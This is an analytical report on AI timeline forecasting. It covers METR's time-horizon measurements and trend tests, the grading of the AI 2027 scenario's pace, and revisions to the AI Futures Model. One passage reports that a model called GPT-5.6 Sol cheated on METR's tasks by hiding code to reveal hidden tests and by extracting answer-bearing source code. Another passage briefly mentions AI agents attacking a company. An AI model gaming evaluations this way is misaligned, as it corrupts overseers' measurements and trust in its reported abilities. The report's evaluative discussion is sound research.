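Of Karnofsky's figures, the one that looks weakest is 50%, the highest probability he could defend for transformative AI by 2036. Alexander describes current opinion as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and anyone whose median is 2030 would put the probability for 2036 well above 50%. This is a change in informed opinion and doesn't refute the figure, since the forecast hasn't resolved. Many current forecasts are also about AI that matches people at intellectual work. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on economic growth, which might take several more years to appear. The lower figure of 10% looks safe as a minimum.

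Someone who gives 50% by 2036 can consistently give 75% by 2060, the highest defensible figure for that year, if they think the chance after 2036 falls to about 3% a year. That is a reasonable view for anyone who expects the present growth in compute to end around 2031 and doubts that progress would continue without it. For someone who expects progress to continue despite the slowdown, 75% is too low.

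The lower figures for 2060 and 2100 will take much longer to judge, but some evidence is coming soon. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, developers will pass the short-task anchor's median in about 2028 and the medium-task anchor's in about 2031. If transformative AI still has not appeared after developers have had a fair chance to use the medium-task anchor's median compute, that would rule out roughly the lower half of Cotra's distribution. The weight on "none of these" would double from 10% to 20%, and the model could give at most 80% for 2100, which is still far above Karnofsky's minimum of one in three.

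## METR's time-horizon trend and its first out-of-sample tests

The checks on Cotra's model mostly concerned inputs to AI systems, such as chips and money, because the model predicts very little about what those systems will be able to do before transformative AI arrives. METR measures that ability directly. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. METR published the first trend in March 2025, and new AI models to test it on came out within a year. The AI Futures Model uses time horizons as an input, so the test results matter for its forecasts too.

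### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. Most came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. The other 66, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people seconds. The researchers needed these short tasks because the oldest models fail at almost all longer ones.

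METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and their attempts took a total of 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves. Each AI system, meaning a model with software that lets it run commands, tried each task about eight times, and METR scored each attempt as a success or a failure.

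Models fail more often as tasks get longer. To turn this into one number, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. Solving for $p = 0.8$ gives the 80% time horizon:

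$$h_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

The 80% time horizons in the study were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. If the ratio is five, $\beta$ is about 0.86, and a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours would have an 80% chance of succeeding on a 24-minute task, a 36% chance on a four-hour task and a 12% chance on a 20-hour task.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Even among tasks as long as a model's 50% time horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

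### From single models to a trend

Kwa and colleagues drew a straight line through the logarithm of the time horizon against each model's release date, which amounts to assuming exponential growth:

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D}.$$

$H_0$ is the time horizon at the start, $t$ is the number of days since then, and $D$ is the doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. In the best fit, the time horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% time horizon doubled every 204 days. The researchers trusted the slope more than any single measurement, because a batch of tasks that is unusually easy for AI raises every model's time horizon together.

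METR's researchers extended the line to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Reaching that length from one hour takes 7.4 doublings, a little over four years at 207 days each, and their central estimate was mid-2029. The 80% interval, mid-2028 to mid-2030, covers noise in the data but not a change in the trend. Most of their uncertainty came from doubts about the trend and about how well the tasks represent real work. OpenAI's o3 already lay well above the line, which was a sign of change. If growth continued at the pace of the 2024 and 2025 models, they thought the date could fall in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had only seven frontier models from that period.

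In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. The table shows how the doubling time depends on the tasks and the start date of the fit.

| Models released since | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old measurements for the earliest models |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
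| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Fitting only recent models makes progress look faster on either suite. Changing the tasks also made it look faster, because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The differences are within the statistical uncertainty, but a forecast that extends the trend for several years depends heavily on which of these numbers it uses.

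### Projecting from February 2025 to February 2026

An out-of-sample test compares a trend with data that was not used to fit it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a time horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January table. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, and METR estimates its time horizon at about 12 hours. Doubling every 207 days would give growth by a factor of $2^{346/207} \approx 3.2$ over that period, to about three hours, while doubling every 89 days would give about 15 hours.

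| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Projected at 207 days | Projected at 89 days | METR's estimate and interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 164 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 2.5 hours | 8.4 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 3.2 hours | 15 hours | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The seven-month trend predicted time horizons below METR's interval for all three models. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes is exact, Opus 4.6's 12 hours a year later implies a doubling every 96 days, or every 57 to 144 days across the interval for Opus 4.6. But METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. Starting from 106 minutes, the seven-month trend reaches 5.6 hours, just inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

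The 89-day trend did better partly because METR fitted it to some of the results used to test it. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were both in the January data, so only Opus 4.6 is a new result. A fairer test starts from Opus 4.5 and predicts Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days later. Over so short a period, a seven-month doubling time predicts 6.8 hours and an 89-day doubling time predicts 9.4, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 contains both. So the first year of data is strong evidence against a doubling time of seven months, but much weaker evidence about whether 89 days is right.

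A forecaster in early 2025 would have done better to assume a four-month doubling time than the headline seven months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) restates the original finding as a doubling every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. The four-month trend predicts a time horizon of 7.1 hours for Opus 4.6, which is below the measured estimate but within its interval. Kwa and colleagues had reported this faster trend, but with low confidence because it was based on few models.

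The 60-minute and 12-hour estimates also come from slightly different methods. METR published the first before it corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, and the second after. METR says the mistake changed its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Without the correction, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 could have been as high as 15 hours, which would have matched the fast projection almost exactly.

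### A forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of the time horizon on 14 January 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how she made it. At the time, Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She thought growth might have sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

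That median implies a doubling about every 185 days, so her adjustment for faster growth was small. Two weeks after her forecast, METR published a doubling time of 89 days. At that rate, the time horizon would pass 120 hours by the end of December, three times her 80th percentile.

Opus 4.6 came out three weeks after her forecast. Its measured time horizon was 12 hours, half her median, and even the slow trend would go from there to 24 hours by early September. By 5 March she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the measurement had become so noisy, but she still revised her view. Her forecast resolves at the end of the year, but by the spring the measurements had a problem that makes it hard to resolve at all.

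### Too few long tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, its 50% time horizon falls at task lengths with little data, and the estimate depends on the slope of the fitted curve. For example, if a model succeeds on 75% of four-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is about 14 hours with a slope of 0.86 and 25 hours with a slope of 0.6. This sensitivity is why the March correction mattered. It fixed an error in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. A small change to this penalty can move the estimate for a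 strong model by hours while hardly affecting a weak one.

In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for the model's time horizon and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything longer. The slow trend implies just under four hours for that spring, so Mythos Preview is more evidence against it. The fast trend implies a little over 20 hours, and the lower bound can't show whether growth was at that rate or well above it.

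OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a different weakness in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The trade magazine R&D World reports three time horizons for Sol, each based on a different way of scoring these attempts. The last column of the table gives the doubling time each one implies since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

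| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 139 days |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) | 79 days |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | 60 days or less |

METR does not consider any of the three measurements robust. Under the standard rule, Sol would be slightly worse than Opus 4.6, which came out more than four months earlier. If Sol were the best model at the end of 2026, Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours would be far too high under the standard rule and far too low under the others.

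METR's later work relies less on the old suite. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate hard tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly, and also tested the model's judgement of conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations of public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The updated time-horizon plot adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

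Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The new tasks restore some room at the top of the scale but change what it measures, so a jump between the old plot and the new one could come from the change in tasks as much as from changes in the models.

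### What a long time horizon means in practice

According to the journalist Derek Thompson, Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph". METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Its study of other domains found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

METR's task lengths are based on how long the work takes people with no background in the particular project, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI on some of METR's own software repairs, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI's results fitted the contractors' times. An eight-hour task on METR's scale may therefore take an hour for somebody who knows the project.

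The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues considered the messier half of the tasks closer to real work, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of that half. The article argues that METR should have made this its main result. But Kwa and colleagues also found that performance rose at a similar rate on both halves. If that holds for real jobs, the graph overstates what AI can do today but shows the right growth rate.

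An error only in the level of the time horizon shifts a forecast by a fixed amount of time, as an error in the compute requirement does in Cotra's model. If a model's time horizon on real tasks is 1/33 as long as on METR's, the delay is five doublings, which is 15 months if each doubling takes 89 days and just under three years if each takes 207. If the horizon grew more slowly on real work, the delay would get longer every year.

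In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that both the level and the growth rate of METR's trend are wrong. He compared estimates on METR's scale with published results from OpenAI and Google on AI agents doing research tasks inside the companies. He estimated that the agents could complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google, with 80% success. The estimates on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times longer. METR's contractors could account for much of that gap. If they account for a factor of five to 18, only a factor of two to eight is left to explain. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% figure rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

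OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two points gives these time horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
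| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% time horizon doubled about every five months, slower than METR's trend since 2024 but faster than its trend since 2019. The 80% time horizon hardly moved, as Naam found. The agents got much better at sometimes finishing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. These estimates are crude, because two points always fit the curve perfectly and the 80% figures lie far outside the data's range. Researchers may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the estimates conflict with METR's finding that the 50% and 80% time horizons grow at the same rate, and a planner who needs dependable AI should pay more attention to the 80% figure.

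### Whether the trend bends upward

METR found that exponential growth fitted the time horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a finite date. But Kwa and colleagues mention a reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually. An AI that could do any task a person can would have an infinite time horizon, which a quantity that doubles at a fixed rate never reaches. This argument doesn't show when growth would speed up, and it could be years after AI has become good enough for most purposes.

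The doubling times get shorter the later the fit begins, which could mean that growth is steadily accelerating or that it sped up once, around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, favors the second explanation. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute and can no longer expand so quickly. If growth is steadily accelerating, the doubling time should instead keep getting shorter.

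Recent measurements are too noisy to separate the two. The time horizon doubled every 89 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, every 188 days between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, and every 62 days between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The middle interval alone would suggest that progress had slowed to its old pace, but ten weeks later the pace seemed to triple.

Other evidence comes from METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published in November 2026 with heavy redactions. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its central finding was that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. If so, there is reason to expect the bend to continue, since better AI would speed up research further.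 Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the increase. If so, the pace depends on budgets that can't grow this fast for long. The investigation used an index of general ability, not time horizons, so it supports a bend in METR's trend only if the two keep moving together.

The competing doubling rates now give dates close enough to test. From 12 hours in February 2026, a month-long time horizon is 3.8 doublings away. AI would reach it in January 2027 if the time horizon doubles every 89 days, or in April 2028 if it doubles every 207 days, the original pace. Even the later date is over a year before the original central estimate. To check either date, METR would need month-long tasks with known human times. Three people attempting each of ten such tasks would take about 5,000 hours, twice the total for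 all the human attempts behind the original suite. METR will therefore probably have to estimate the lengths, as it already does for most of its long tasks.

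## AI 2027: scoring a dated scenario by its pace

Unlike METR's trend, which extends a single measurement into the future, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) puts dates on many measurements and connects them in a story in which AI overtakes people at every task during 2027. Five forecasters published it in April 2025, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

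AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands for whichever American developer is ahead. Kokotajlo and Lifland put many of the checkable numbers, including benchmark scores, chip counts and budgets, in the footnotes.

| Scenario date | Event | Checkable quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents that do everyday computer tasks appear, but few people use them | 65% on OSWorld (computer use), 85% on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) |
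| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the largest data centres yet | Chips equal to 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, 2 gigawatts of power |
| Early 2026 | AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster | 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench (hacking), a valuation of \$1 trillion |
| Mid-2026 | China's government starts to merge the country's AI projects | Almost half of China's AI compute in one collective |
| Late 2026 | AI disrupts the job market for junior programmers | \$35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain over the year |
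| March 2027 | OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which can do any coding task its best engineer can, faster and more cheaply | Algorithmic progress four times as fast as without AI |
| Rest of 2027 | AI comes to exceed people at all tasks | None yet |

The 50% speed-up in early 2026 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it, counting the time spent waiting for experiments. The rest of the scenario depends on this speed-up, because each AI helps build the next one.

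For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extended straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, their scenario has AI accelerate its own development, and they warned that they were substantially more uncertain about that period. They thought the final stretch, which takes about a year in the scenario, could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower.

The AI 2027 team chose 2027 because it was their most likely single year, though their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, they kept the earlier date because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying.

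### From a late arrival to a speed

A grader who only asks whether each prediction came true on time treats one that was a month late like one that never happened. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimated how fast the world is moving through the scenario. They take a value that has been observed, such as a company's revenue, and find the date at which the scenario had the same value. If $s_0$ is the start of the scenario, $s$ the date at which the value was due and $t$ the date at which it arrived, then

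$$\text{pace} = \frac{s-s_0}{t-s_0}.$$

A pace of 100% means the world is on schedule, and 50% means it has taken twice as long as the scenario to get this far.

OpenAI's valuation is one of the predictions in the project's public spreadsheet. It stood at \$300 billion when the scenario came out at the start of April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches \$500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached it in October. The scenario's rise took 2.5 months, counting to the middle of June, and the real one took six, counting to the start of October, so the valuation grew at $2.5/6$, or about 42%, of the scenario's pace. Lifland later quoted the project's own figure as 44%, and the difference probably comes from the exact days used.

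The measured pace depends on the measurement date, because a private company's official valuation changes only when it sells shares. If OpenAI's valuation was still \$500 billion at the end of December, the pace had dropped to 28% by then. By the spring of 2026, Lifland judged from trading in private shares that valuations had nearly caught up with the scenario's \$1 trillion, which would put the pace close to 100%. One reader preferred to wait for official figures.

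Many quantities also need a curve between the dated points, and the choice of curve can change the result substantially. METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew at 104% of the pace of a central trajectory from the project's April 2025 model. The curve originally published with the scenario contained an error, and against that curve the same measurements gave 66%. The project thinks its newer model would have given a figure between the two.

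### The grading of February 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded 15 quantitative predictions using data up to the end of 2025. When they averaged by category, they estimated that the world had moved at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the method, which they summarised as 65%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The single-prediction figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Kokotajlo and Lifland preferred the category figures because both are more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of compute than about the compute itself. That is a good reason to give compute less weight, but with only a handful of categories, one very low category can pull the headline figure down a long way.

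The low score was for the speed-up of AI research, which moved at 17% of the scenario's pace. After the group wrote the scenario, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025. By the end of the year, it had risen only to about the level they had originally estimated for early 2025. Part of the low score therefore comes from correcting the starting point.

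The table lists the clearest hits and misses from this grading and from the next one in August 2026.

| Prediction | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | \$18 billion | About \$20 billion |
| China's share of AI compute, 2026 | About 12% | Still a reasonable estimate, according to the project |
| Lag of Chinese models, mid-2026 | About six months | Four or seven months, in different versions of the August update |
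| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | Three to nine months | Zero to two months |
| Centralisation of China's AI projects, mid-2026 | Under way | No sign of it |
| Security against criminal hackers and insiders, mid-2026 | Achieved | Not achieved |
| Public concern about AI, 2026 | Rising in a chosen survey | No change in that survey |

The slow progress on SWE-bench Verified may be weaker evidence about AI than it seems. OpenAI has since said that the benchmark has flawed tests and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Flawed tests make scores too low and seeing solutions makes them too high, so it isn't clear whether a better test would have shown faster or slower progress.

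The project also judged many of the scenario's statements without numbers, such as the claim that agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. It found most of these correct or nearly so. Some were easy to get right, and the project admitted that the scenario's description of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when the scenario came out. Others depend on a generous reading. The project counted the scenario's warning about AI and bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models to higher risk levels. One reader objected that the companies had raised the levels as a precaution and had not shown that a novice could build a weapon with AI's help.

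### The regrading of August 2026

Six months later the AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, again depending on the indicators and how it averaged them, and used 75% as a single figure. For this update it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025 as out of date, and did not grade the leading Chinese company's budget because there was too little data. It also split the research speed-up into two estimates, one for publicly available AI models and one for models that companies use internally.

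The rise from 65% to 75% therefore only partly reflects faster progress. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up, but the project had also removed the SWE-bench prediction, which was one of the worst results. Removing the compute predictions probably lowered the figure, as those had been mostly on schedule. Old predictions are weak evidence of the current pace, so there is a case for dropping them when estimating it, but they should all be kept when judging how good the scenario was as a forecast.

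The project's largest error was its forecast of public concern about AI. Its members wondered whether the survey they had chosen was a poor measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter on the forum version of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) trusted the survey more than the members' impression. The commenter argued that people who follow AI closely mostly hear from others who do, and that the public had paid little attention when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. The project conceded in reply that, without other evidence, people should trust the chosen metric over a subjective impression.

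The project also replied, more convincingly, that the speed of AI progress doesn't depend on whether the public notices it, so the survey bears on the scenario's accuracy but not its dates, and perhaps should never have been in the pace score. The commenter agreed. But the project reached this conclusion after the survey had produced its worst result, and leaving the survey out would raise the score and bring the forecast date forward. If the project had decided in April 2025 which indicators bear on the date, there would be no reason to suspect that the result influenced the choice.

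### Extrapolating the pace

The scenario has full coding automation at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. If the world keeps moving at 75% of the scenario's pace, this takes

$$\frac{21}{0.75} = 28 \text{ months},$$

which runs to the end of July 2027. The project's footnote does the same sum in years, as $(2027-2025.25)\times(1/0.75)+2025.25 \approx 2027.6$, and describes the result as mid-2027. The table repeats the calculation for the other figures from the two gradings.

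| Pace | Source of the figure | Months after April 2025 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | 36 | April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline, February | 32 | December 2027 |
| 75% | Single figure, August | 28 | End of July 2027 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions, February | 25 | May 2027 |
| 90% | Top of the range, August | 23 | March 2027 |

The gradings thus support any date from March 2027 to April 2028. The choice of starting milestone adds a few more months, because the superhuman coder appears in the scenario only in March 2027. Stretching the 23 months to that point at 75% of the scenario's pace gives about the end of October 2027. The choice of milestone may be why *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives 2028 for a 65% pace, while the table has December 2027.

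In February, Kokotajlo and Lifland also stretched the scenario's one-year period between automated coding and superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then corrected for an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and staff at AI companies, which moved the period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. The August formula has no such correction, and adding one of the same size would put coding automation in early 2028.

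Kokotajlo gave the result little weight. In August he took his date mainly from the project's timeline model, and moved it one month earlier because of the pace calculation. He found it interesting that the two roughly agreed, though they are not fully independent because he helped build both. The project's members tried not to look at the model's results while choosing its inputs, but conceded that they might still have been biased towards their existing views.

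### Testing the pace method

Kokotajlo and Lifland are grading their own work, but their spreadsheet is public, so others can check the arithmetic, and outsiders have assessed the same predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, and described them as weeks rather than months late. A one-month delay after about four and a half months is a pace of 82%, so this favourable verdict is consistent with a result of about 80%. The verdict fits computer use better than coding, where the best score on SWE-bench Verified was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. The maintainer of *AI 2027 Tracker*, who has no connection with the project, uses weekly runs of AI agents to collect evidence on the predictions and personally approves every change of status.

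Self-grading has not obviously made the scores too high. Kokotajlo thinks the 17% for the research speed-up was too low, because the speed-up had been growing about as fast as the group expected, from a lower starting point. If he is right, a ratio is the wrong way to describe the delay. A pace of 17% would put coding automation in 2035, but if the speed-up is following the expected curve about nine months late and the lag stays constant, the date is about October 2027. These dates are almost eight years apart, and it would take a year or two of data on the speed-up to tell which description is right. In August, the project accepted that "pace" was a less natural description for this indicator than for the others.

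Even when everyone agrees on the indicators, a milestone's projected date can depend on whether the project averages speeds or dates. If one indicator moves at 50% of the scenario's pace and another at 100%, their average pace is 75%, so a milestone due after 21 months in the scenario would arrive after 28. Calculating a date from each indicator separately gives 42 and 21 months, which average 31.5. Averaging dates gives slow indicators more weight, and there is no obvious reason to prefer averaging speeds.

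The pace score also has no baseline, so it doesn't show whether a simpler forecast would have been closer. The AI Digest's survey of 421 people about 2025 covers some of the same benchmarks.

| Test | *AI 2027*, for early 2026 | Survey median, for the end of 2025 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 85% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 80% | 60% | 72.6% |

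The scenario was closer on Cybench and OSWorld, and the survey was closer on RE-Bench. The comparison is slightly unfair to the scenario because its figures were for a few months later. The result also depends on Epoch AI's correction of the best OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6%. With the original figure, the survey would have been closer on two of the three benchmarks. The scenario would be unlikely to beat a "trend continues" baseline by much, because the group mostly extended trends for 2025 and 2026.

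If Kokotajlo's median for the events of mid-2027 was really mid-2028, he expected them after 39 months instead of 27. That is an average pace of 69%, close to the measured pace of 65% to 75%. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, much later than either grading suggests, although he may have expected the early predictions to arrive on time and the later ones to slip.

That possibility is the method's most serious problem. The early indicators mostly test whether trends in compute, revenue and benchmark scores continued, but the dates in 2027 depend on AI speeding up research. A sceptic who thinks AI will write excellent code but still be unable to run a research project could have predicted the same revenue and Cybench score, so a pace of 100% on those indicators would give them no reason to expect the milestone in 2027. One critic described *AI 2027* as an ordinary continuation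 of trends until early 2027 followed by a huge jump, and argued that the continuation does not imply the jump.

Kokotajlo and Lifland have replied to parts of this. Kokotajlo argues that revenue is a fairly direct measure of what AI can do in the real world, since companies pay for it. Lifland expects plenty of evidence that separates the two views before AI matches people at everything, although it will need careful interpretation. The two also wrote in February that, even at the end of 2026, it would probably be hard to be highly confident about whether the jump would begin in 2027. The research speed-up is the indicator that best separates the two views, but it is the hardest to measure. Most of the evidence comes from staff surveys. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. The effect on research as a whole is much smaller,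 because researchers still have to wait for compute.

### A scorecard with verdicts instead of speeds

An outside grader used a different method on *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years after it appeared, the grader judged eight of its major predictions and found three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. Those on track included growth in effective compute of about tenfold a year, close to the 10.7-fold that Alexander reports, and a huge rise in spending on data centres.

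The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. The grader put the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind the leaders. Another reader thought they were much further behind and considered the prediction a miss, but not a clear one.

The main attraction of the pace score is that it can be turned into a date, which verdicts can't. But verdicts can record that events took a different course. As far as the AI Futures Project can tell, China's government hasn't started centralising its AI projects, and a pace such as 50% would misdescribe that. The project discusses such cases in its comments and leaves them out of the percentage, so a reader who sees only "75%" learns how late the trends are but not that other parts of the scenario went differently.

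The grader of Aschenbrenner's essay also wrote down in advance what would change each verdict. The verdict on open models would go back to "open" if those models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. A similar rule for *AI 2027*, listing which indicators count towards the date and when the project may drop them, would make the next regrading easier to compare with the last.

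## The AI Futures Model and what changed at each revision

The dates in *AI 2027* came with a timeline model. The AI Futures Project has since corrected that model, replaced it with a new one and updated the new one three times, most recently in November 2026. A forecast date can move because new data arrive, or because the modellers change the equations, revise their estimate of a number nobody can measure, or start forecasting a different event. Most of the revisions combined several of these. Kokotajlo and Lifland enter their own inputs and then adjust the output by judgement, so each version gives at least two medians.

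### A curve that hardly depended on its starting point

The April 2025 model forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive. In the scenario, it arrives in March 2027. One variant of the model extended METR's time horizons to the task length the modellers thought such a coder would need. The other extrapolated benchmark scores and added time for the gap between benchmarks and real work. Their medians were in 2027 and 2028. The scenario's date also had an earlier source. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something.

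In many of its simulated futures, the time-horizon variant assumed growth faster than exponential, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that this shape largely fixed the answer whatever the data. If the first doubling takes $D$ months, then $n$ doublings take

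$$T = D\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10D\,(1-0.9^{\,n}).$$

The total never reaches $10D$, however large $n$ is. If the first doubling takes five months, AI reaches every time horizon, however long, within 50 months. The table shows how long it would take to reach month-long tasks from three starting points. The first is roughly the 80% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

| Time horizon at the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling five months |
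|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 31 months | 47 months |
| 15 seconds | 40 months | 76 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 50 months | 19 years |

With the accelerating curve, a forecaster who believed that AI could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would expect month-long tasks just a year and a half later than one who used METR's measurement. The measured level of ability, which took METR thousands of hours of human work to establish, therefore has little effect on the forecast. The data still matter for the length of the first doubling, because halving that length halves every wait in the table.

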